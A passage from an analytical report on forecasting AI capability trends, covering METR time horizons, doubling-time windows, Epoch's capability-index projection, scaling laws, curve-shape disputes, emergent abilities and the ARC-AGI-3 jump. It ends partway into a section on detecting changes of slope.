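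This is evidence against treating the logarithm of task length as an interval scale of difficulty for AI. It affects some comparisons more than others. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so part of the growth after its release came from crossing the easy range. The frontier has since passed 30 minutes, and above that point the relationship looks straight up to the longest tasks tested. It may not stay straight for tasks of a week or a month. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the difficulty curve alongside the horizons whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks, so that readers can check.

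Even a perfectly straight relationship wouldn't solve the y-axis problem, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) attributes to every measure of AI capability. Progressing from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might take a small technical step, while progressing from one-day tasks to two-day tasks might require a new way of remembering earlier work. Human time still has an advantage over ECI points, because people who disagree about what an eight-hour task is worth at least know what they are disagreeing about.

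### Software tasks and the choice of 50 percent

METR's time horizons describe software and related technical work. Rein said METR chose this work because the dangers it worries about most depend on AI's abilities in software, cybersecurity and AI research, because companies concentrate on these fields, and because a program can check the results. He accepted the objection that measuring only this work overstates what models can do elsewhere. But he replied that if the methods companies use to improve models in software are general, the companies may be able to apply them to other fields fairly easily once there is a commercial reason.

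Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin points out that none of the paper's models, which date from early 2025 or before, succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. But performance had improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones. Messiness therefore seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth, at least over the modest range in METR's suite. More recent figures from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that the horizons in these figures are far shorter than estimates based on METR's chart.

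Critics also object to the 50 percent threshold, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues also report 80 percent horizons, which were about one-fifth as long but grew in a similar way. The two measures can diverge between successive models, however. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, from 137 to 289 minutes, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes.

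Part of this contrast is probably noise. METR fitted a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that a single shared slope predicts models' results better. With a shared slope, the 80 percent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so both grow at the same rate.

The 50 percent threshold also has a statistical advantage, because faulty tasks distort higher thresholds more. If 5 percent of tasks were impossible to pass, a model with Opus 4.5's curve on the sound tasks would appear to have a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours instead of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon would fall from 27 minutes to about 17, a much larger proportional drop, and it would have no 99 percent horizon. The 50 percent horizon is therefore better for comparing models. But a manager deciding which tasks to hand over without checking the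 results needs a horizon for a success rate well above 80 percent, which METR's suite is poorly designed to measure.

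## Projecting a benchmark trend forward

The third premise of the argument from benchmark trends is that past progress on a scale indicates future progress. Forecasters rely on this premise whenever they extend a trend line beyond the latest model. They can extend the trend over time using only dates and scores, without asking what causes it. Or they can predict scores from the inputs to a model, mainly training compute, which also lets them ask what would happen if investment slowed.

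### Series, window and curve

Before calculating anything, a forecaster who extends a trend over time has to choose which results to include, how far back to start, and what shape of curve to fit. For METR's time horizons the usual choice is an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 H(t)=\log_2 H_0+\frac{t}{T}$$

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *T* is the doubling time. Fitting the curve means finding the *H*₀ and *T* that minimize the squared errors in log₂ *H*.

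The window has a large effect on the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) came with three doubling times. The one since 2019 has to rely on older estimates for early models such as GPT-2, which METR didn't re-estimate on the new suite:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

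Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months with their November 2026 update, which means tenfold growth in a year. People often quote such figures without the period they cover. Newsroom America, for instance, gives four months for METR's original chart, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months, for the whole period since 2019.

A short window follows recent conditions more closely, but it contains fewer models over less time, so random errors affect its slope more. If a forecaster has *n* models released at even intervals over *W* years, and each measured horizon has a random error of *s* doublings, the standard error of the growth rate is about

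$$\frac{s\sqrt{12}}{W\sqrt{n}}$$

doublings a year. With errors of half a doubling, ten models over 20 months give a standard error of 0.33, and 14 models over seven years give 0.07. The growth rates themselves are 4.1 doublings a year since 2024 and 1.9 since 2019, so random errors of this size are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The difference could still exaggerate how much faster AI is improving, because the leading models crossed Nguyen and Fithian's easy range (2 to 30 minutes) in 2023 and 2024.

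The latest models also strongly influence a short trend. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. He thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so imprecise.

A METR researcher's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, shows how the choice of window changes a forecast. When its author made forecasts in early 2026, the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The doubling time of 88.6 days would have implied about 116 hours from the same starting point.

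Choosing the series means deciding which models to include. A trend through public models leaves out those that companies use internally but haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included new models that weren't yet public.

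In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the choice of data series changes the interpretation of the trend as well as the numerical estimate. He accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, though he doubts that reading. He thinks the internal models rule it out. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

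A forecaster could also use results from real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but the result suggests much shorter horizons than METR's and somewhat slower growth. Naam finds that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

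### From 12 hours to a working month

A forecaster with a starting point and a doubling time can calculate when the trend will reach any threshold. Suppose we want to know when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, which is a working month if a year has 2,000 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in early February 2026.

1. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/12, or 13.9.
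2. That is log₂ 13.9, or 3.8 doublings.
3. At 88.6 days each, the doublings take 337 days, which gives January 2027. At 130.8 days they take 497 days (June 2027), and at 196.5 days they take 746 days (February 2028).

Changing the window alone therefore moves the date by 13 months. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon must double 5.1 times to reach a working month if it starts at 5 hours, compared with 1.3 times if it starts at 66.

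| Doubling time | Starting at 66 hours | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | June 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 130.8 days | July 2026 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 196.5 days | October 2026 | February 2028 | October 2028 |

The dates now span more than two years. The dates in the table's corners are less likely than those in the middle, because each combines an unlikely starting point with one end of the range of doubling times. All three dates in the 66-hour column have passed, and the best-known result since then is GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week, so the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was probably well below 66 hours.

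Forecasters can narrow the range by restarting the projection from each new measurement. If we take Astra's horizon as 40 hours in September 2026, a working month is 2.1 doublings away. The three doubling times then give March, May and October 2027, a spread of seven months instead of 13. The spread grows in proportion to the number of doublings left, so it is much wider for a horizon of a working year. Reaching that would take another 3.6 doublings after the working month, or between about 10 months and two years more.

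None of these ranges allows for a change in the trend itself. They also hold only if 40 hours on METR's new suite is equivalent to 40 hours on the old one.

### Epoch AI's forecast from the joined scale

A projection on a scale that combines many benchmarks can continue after one test saturates. Ho and colleagues made one in late 2025 with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that the capability of the best available models had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. For comparison, 0.55 units is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended the line for three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

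To make 4.4 easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted capabilities into METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that had both values and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula is

$$H=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

with *H* in minutes. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's measurements. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues report a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30.

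The published 17 weeks seems to refer to calendar weeks of 168 hours rather than working weeks of 40. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks, and 17 is closer to 11. Seventeen calendar weeks contain as many hours as 71 working weeks, so a reader who imagines a four-month project would greatly underestimate the forecast.

Ho and colleagues give the horizon's doubling time as about 5 months in their main text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote matches the formula. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by *e*^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which is 2.9 doublings a year, or one about every 4 months. A doubling time of 5 months corresponds to the slow end of their interval, 0.45 units a year.

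Most of the uncertainty comes from the conversion and the length of the projection. No model that Ho and colleagues used for the conversion had a horizon of more than a few hours, so the forecast extends both the trend and the formula far beyond the data. The further it extends, the more a small error in the formula's slope matters. If the slope were 3.3 instead of 3.69, and the curve still passed through GPT-5, the horizon at 4.4 would be half as long. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

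### Predicting scores from training compute

Projection from inputs starts with something that changes smoothly. During the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 25 percent, its loss on that token is ln(1/0.25), or 1.39. Researchers have found that the average loss falls with training compute *C* in a regular way, called a scaling law:

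$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-k}$$

*E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A company can train several small models, estimate *E*, *A* and *k* from their losses, and calculate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Sarma and colleagues consider this regularity one of the few inputs to AI forecasts that are genuinely predictive.

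Customers and governments don't care about loss, though, so a second step has to connect it to a benchmark score. In the best-known early success, OpenAI skipped this step and predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, directly from compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded it before GPT-4's training had finished.

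OpenAI used the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems because this quantity fell smoothly as compute increased. Suppose its value is 2.0 for a small model, 1.4 for one with ten times the compute, and 0.98 for one with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase multiplies the value by 0.7. After three more tenfold increases, it should be 0.34, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 71 percent, up from 38 percent for the largest of these three models.

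The forecast was accurate for most groups of problems. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Unlike an outsider forecasting next year's models, OpenAI also knew how much compute it was using and could keep its training method the same across the small models and the large one.

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) tested how well published results could be used to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for single tasks. Errors on different tasks partly cancel in an average, so a forecaster can be fairly confident about the overall score and still have little idea which tasks will improve. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen's work, add that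 prediction is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a later paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, explains why the second step can fail on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two models both give the correct option a probability of 30 percent. The first gives the other options 25, 25 and 20 percent, so it picks the correct one. The second gives them 40, 20 and 10 percent, so it picks a wrong one. Their loss on the correct answer is the same, but the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0. To predict the score, a forecaster must also know how the probabilities of the wrong options change as models grow.

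Failures of this kind seem to be common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier results and found that benchmark performance followed a simple, predictable relationship with loss in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the relationship completely. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported better results from predicting accuracy directly from compute than from a two-step method, because errors build up across the two steps. But their models had at most 17 billion parameters and, like OpenAI but unlike an outsider, they controlled the training data.

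Since late 2024, the connection between loss and scores has weakened for another reason. Companies now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which models attempt problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This can raise scores in mathematics and programming a great deal without improving the prediction of ordinary text. Two models with the same loss before this stage may therefore score very differently, depending on how much training followed. A forecaster would need a separate scaling law for this stage and the data to fit it.

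### Missing compute figures

Outsiders often lack even the compute figures. Costa tried to build a forecast from compute and METR's time horizons, using public records on 62 models up to August 2026. He couldn't, and wrote about the reasons instead.

| | Models | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

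All the open-weight models in the sample, which anyone can download and run, had a compute estimate but no horizon. Most of the closed models had a horizon but no compute estimate, and no closed model released in 2026 had a compute estimate. Costa could therefore use only seven of the 62 models, all released before 2026.

The gaps aren't random, because companies have become more secretive as their models have improved. If the newest models use compute more efficiently than the seven did, a line through the seven would underestimate the gains from the next increase in compute. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that compute caused the gains, since training methods and data improved and the amount of reasoning at test time increased over the same years. Costa also found that 73 percent of the quantitative results in his records came from METR's programme. These results share tasks and methods,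 so they aren't independent checks on one another.

Companies could fill part of this gap. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and has urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A long series of these figures would show whether the first stage of training is still producing steady gains. Comparing companies would be harder, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens. A forecaster would still need the second step, from loss to scores.

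### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Projections of time horizons have so far assumed exponential growth, mostly on empirical grounds. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's original exponential fit explained 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and that METR found it much better than a linear or hyperbolic fit. The trend also held from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, even though companies changed their training methods considerably.

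Ge and colleagues, however, argue that a curve that levels off fits the same data at least as well. They took METR's 15 frontier models up to November 2025 and fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms. METR had reported that the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where growth starts to slow, would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

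That comparison favours their curve for two reasons. The curve has one more parameter, and they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Fitting in minutes gives the longest horizons the most weight. Being 10 percent off on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while being 50 percent off on a horizon of 4 minutes adds only 4. The inflection point therefore depends mainly on a handful of models from 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and that they measured the errors on the data they had used for fitting.

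The curve also forecast poorly. An S-shaped curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The longest horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, so an inflection point then would imply a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and its horizon on the same suite was 289 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours on the newer suite. These measurements are very uncertain, but even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours.

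However, Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their second model supports that point better. It treats a language model's capability as the product of a basic ability and an ability to reason at length, each following its own S-shaped curve. It puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024, just after OpenAI introduced the first model trained to reason, and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

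A series of S-shaped curves can combine to look exponential. If capability is the product of three such curves that level off one after another, growth is fastest while all three are rising. The percentage growth rate then falls by about a third of its original value as each curve levels off, and a forecaster with noisy data could miss the first fall. On this view, exponential growth continues only if researchers keep finding new techniques to replace the exhausted ones.

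METR's data don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which all the curves are there from the start. Percentage growth could then only slow down, but METR's doubling time got shorter. The full model can produce a speed-up because reasoning begins with particular AI models, and a technique that nobody has invented yet could produce another speed-up. So the account may be right about the past and still be little help in predicting when growth will end.

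Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If each took 10 percent less, starting from 88.6 days, infinitely many doublings would fit into 886 days. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so such a curve must eventually fail, but it might describe growth for a few years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a possible cause: better models do more of the work of AI research, and the increase in total research effort produces better models. Growth speeds up only if this effect gets stronger with each round. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes this more likely but far from inevitable, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much the extra research effort improves models.

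### Why early data can't settle it

The three types of curve are almost identical until growth approaches the ceiling or the faster doublings have added up. In the next table, all three have a horizon of 12 hours today and a doubling time of about four months. One is exponential, one levels off at 480 hours, and in the third each doubling takes 3 percent less time than the last.

| Months from today | −12 | −6 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
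|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 1.5 h | 4.3 h | 12 h | 82 h | 298 h | 446 h |
| Exponential | 1.5 h | 4.2 h | 12 h | 96 h | 768 h | 6,100 h |
| Faster than exponential | 1.7 h | 4.4 h | 12 h | 103 h | 1,100 h | 15,500 h |

Over the past year, the curves differ by at most about 13 percent, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. Even a year from now, we couldn't tell which curve was right by measuring one model. After three years, the highest curve is about 35 times the lowest.

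A distant ceiling hardly affects growth. On an S-shaped curve, percentage growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a time horizon of 12 hours, with a ceiling of 480, growth is only 2.5 percent slower than on an exponential curve. With a ceiling of 4,800 hours, it would be 0.25 percent slower, and no existing test of time horizons could detect the difference. The estimated ceiling therefore depends mostly on noise in the last few data points. This may be why METR and Ge et al. found such different inflection points when they fitted the same type of curve to largely the same models.

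A longer history makes the estimate of the average growth rate more precise, but results from 2019 models provide almost no evidence about a ceiling thousands of times higher than their horizons. More accurate measurements near the frontier would help, but they require many tasks that are longer than current models can manage. Knowing what causes the growth would help even more, because someone who knows that an input is about to run out can expect growth to slow before the slowdown appears in the scores.

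### What has to continue

Projecting a trend forward in time implicitly assumes that the factors driving it will keep advancing at their past rates. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year, with one and a half doublings due to growth in compute and the rest to better methods. If compute then starts taking twice as long to double, the horizon will double 2.25 times a year, and its doubling time will lengthen from 4 months to 5.3. If compute had caused all the progress, the same slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to 8 months. Forecasters who agree about the trend and about future spending can therefore still predict different dates, because they disagree about how much each factor contributed to past progress.

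Compute can grow only as fast as companies can pay for chips, data centres and electricity. But according to Infobae, METR was confident that growth in compute wasn't what sped up progress at Anthropic. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Davidson adds that some new methods may work only at larger scales, in which case slower growth in compute would also slow progress in methods.

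Research effort now includes the work of AI agents, and that work is growing at a rate that can't last. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. Another year of such growth would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day. Effort can also shift to other work. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers switched to it. Companies might also slow down deliberately, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed before METR's report.

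Training methods can temporarily speed up benchmark progress in a way that looks permanent on a chart. When reinforcement learning took only a small share of a company's compute, the company could expand it much faster than its total compute. If the share starts at 5 percent, and reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold, the share will reach 78 percent after three years. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. A forecaster who extends the trend from those three years assumes either that companies will find another method with as much room to expand, or that existing methods will become more efficient at the same pace.

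Reinforcement learning also needs tasks whose results can be checked. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America notes that such training has driven the gains in programming and mathematics and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Even in software, week-long tasks are harder to train on, because each attempt takes longer and gives the model only one result to learn from. Companies could divide long projects into parts and check each one, but doing the parts well doesn't guarantee that the whole project succeeds.

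Testers also need checkable tasks, and METR has had to build longer ones as models have improved. If developers and testers both find it easiest to write long tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks, the measured trend could continue on those tasks even after progress on other long tasks slows.

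## Sudden jumps and whether they can be foreseen

A trend projection fails if progress suddenly departs from the trend. A jump in AI progress can mean any of three things. An emergent ability is absent in small models and present in larger ones, regardless of when they were built. A break is a one-time rise above the trend over time, after which progress continues at its old speed. A change of slope is a lasting change in the speed of progress.

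Suppose an index of capability has been rising by 10 points a year, and something happens just after year 2:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| A break of 10 points | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| The slope doubles | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

In year 3 the break and the change of slope give the same score, so a forecaster who sees only that score can't tell which has happened. By year 4 the two scores are 10 points apart, and the gap keeps growing.

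### How common large breaks have been

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures a break by the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once:

$$\text{size in years}=\frac{\text{level reached}-\text{level expected from the old trend}}{\text{old gain per year}}$$

The break in the table is worth one year. AI Impacts applied this measure to about three dozen technological trends, such as the length of bridges and the power of explosives, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020). It judged ten events to be robust breaks of at least 100 years. The first nuclear weapons were worth several thousand years of earlier progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive. The ten also included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a ceramic that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any previously known material.

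About a third of the trends contained at least one such break, and on average there was about one for every thousand years of data on a trend. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends where people suspected a jump. It also examined AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and found that its lead amounted to less than ten years of progress, but there were only two earlier years of results to define the trend.

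The base rate suggests that enormous breaks are rare but possible. It is little help in estimating how often the smaller breaks that matter in AI will happen. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a break worth a hundred years of progress would be 1,400 points. A break worth six months would be far too small for AI Impacts' list, but it would halve the time available to a government preparing for a capability it expected in a year.

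### Abilities that appear above a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, a forecaster can't predict the ability by extending the scores of the smaller models. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Performance rose sharply with the version that had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took about 2 × 10²² calculations to train. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise came at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of college subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

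Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring rule. They found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the key exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option above all the others.

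Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many characters of each answer would have to change to make it correct, and the sharp rise became gradual. With enough extra test questions, even the smaller models scored slightly better than chance under the original rule. They also produced apparent emergence on purpose by applying an all-or-nothing scoring rule to small image-processing networks that were improving smoothly.

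A task with many steps has the same effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others. The chance of completing the task is *p*²⁰. Raising *p* from 90 to 99 percent lifts that chance from 12 to 82 percent. The next table follows a series of models in which each makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

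| Errors per step | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.004% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 60% | 78% |

The error rate falls by the same factor each time, but someone who tested only whole tasks would see almost no improvement for two generations and then rapid progress. Real steps aren't independent, and a good agent can catch some of its own mistakes. If a model with a 10 percent error rate per step learns to correct half of its errors, its success rate on a 20-step task triples, from 12 to 36 percent. Most benchmark scores also follow an S-shaped curve, which makes progress look more sudden.

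### Why all-or-nothing success still matters

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth measure often exists, but it may not be the one people care about. Jason Wei argued in a 2023 blog post that someone who asks a chatbot for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and would not give partial credit for 37. Similarly, a proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For a company deciding whether to hand over a 20-step task, the rise in the success rate from 12 to 82 percent is a real change, even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

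The same applies to dangerous tasks. An AI agent that can do 19 of the 20 steps of a cyberattack may be harmless without an expert to help, but its successor may not need the expert. The smooth measure gives warning because a forecaster who knows the error rate per step can calculate when the whole task will become feasible, provided someone has identified the steps and can test them separately.

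AI can progress gradually and still have consequences that appear only once it crosses a fixed threshold. Much of the argument over emergence is about whether a particular threshold was predictable, which has to be tested case by case.

### Seeing an ability before it appears

Measuring very low success rates can give earlier warning. In the table above, the weakest model completes about one task in 27,000, so a test with 100 attempts would almost certainly record no successes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had small models attempt each problem repeatedly until they passed. The tiny success rates followed a regular trend, which the team used to predict the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model almost exactly before training it. The method needs automatic checking and many attempts, and it can't help if the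 small models never succeed.

Another approach is to look for a threshold in training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On tests such as MMLU, they did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when the team used smoother scoring rules, so the choice of rule doesn't explain every case of emergence.

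Once a company knows the threshold, it can use a scaling law to estimate how much computing power a new model needs to reach it. But the company learns the threshold only when some model has crossed it, so this method cannot predict an ability that no model has yet shown. The value of 2.2 also applies only to that training data and that way of dividing text into tokens.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the threshold in advance. Their method, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, relies on the fact that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models:

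1. Take several small models that can only guess at the task.
2. Train copies of them on different amounts of data from the task, and record how large a model must be, for each amount, before it does better than guessing.
3. Fit a curve to these points and extend it to the case with no extra training.

They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, so they could check the predictions. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If a company increases its compute fourfold each year, this gives about a year's warning. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's coding score from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those forecasts covered problems that the small models could sometimes solve.

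Newer work suggests that some of the suddenness is due to chance in training. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model many times with different random starting points. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. As models got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. A company trains each of its largest models only once, so it would see a failure at one size and a success at a larger one, and might conclude that size alone had caused the change. A forecaster could predict the probability of success, but estimating it takes many training runs at each size.

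These methods all depend on knowing which ability to look for. They also concern the first stage of training, when improvement comes from larger models and more data. Nobody has shown that they work equally well for abilities that come from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

### From 0.5 to 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking rise of 2026 happened on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. When ARC Prize released it in March, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 percent. On 24 July, ARC Prize reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5, and on 3 September it reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness. (Astra's 99.9 percent came from a different harness and doesn't belong in this series.)

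We can apply AI Impacts' measure to Astra's score. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, about 169 days before the Opus 5 result, and Astra's result came 41 days after Opus 5's.

| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | 29.7 | 4.45 |
| Score expected for Astra on that trend | 37% | 56% |
| Astra's actual score | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Astra's lead over the trend | 4.7 months | 11 days |

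Astra was almost five months ahead of the trend when measured in percentage points, but hardly ahead in log-odds, which straighten the S-shaped curve. Two models are a very weak basis for a trend, but the example shows how much the apparent size of a break depends on the scale.

Even in log-odds, the pace was unusually fast. The log-odds rose by 5.8 in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra. At its recent rate, the frontier ECI would have gained about 8 points in that time. On ARC-AGI, the earlier set of visual puzzles, each ECI point adds 0.21 to the log-odds, so 8 points would have added about 1.7.

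There are two likely explanations. The games may be so similar in difficulty that a small gain in general capability unlocks most of them together. Or companies may have particularly improved their models' ability to explore and remember, which the games require and the ECI mostly doesn't measure. We would need results from many models of middling ability to tell these explanations apart.

METR's time horizons rose more smoothly, from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to about 40 hours for Astra over seven months. That is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, close to the existing trend, although the change of task suite makes this comparison rough. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose more like ARC-AGI-3's, from below 10 percent to 97.6 percent in less than ten months, a gain of about 5.9 in log-odds.

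These two tests were new, and their designers had chosen tasks just beyond what models could do. Scores on such tests can be expected to rise rapidly once models are close to being able to do the tasks. A forecaster in March could reasonably have expected the ARC-AGI-3 score to climb steeply at some point. Predicting when was much harder, because a score near zero gives little indication of how far a model is from succeeding.

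### How to detect a change of slope

To look for a change of slope, a forecaster usually fits two straight lines that meet at a date *τ*:

$$y(t)=a+b\,t+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The slope is *b* before the date *τ* and *b* + *c* after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of (*b* + *c*)/*b*. If the forecaster doesn't know *τ* in advance, a computer tries many dates and keeps the one that fits the data best.

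Detection takes time because the two lines are close together at first. Suppose the old trend of 14 points a year is known exactly, eight new leading models appear each year, and each score has a random error of 1.5 points. This error is roughly what the published ECI intervals imply. The next table gives the size of the change in slope as a multiple of its standard error, where a value of about 2 would usually count as good evidence:

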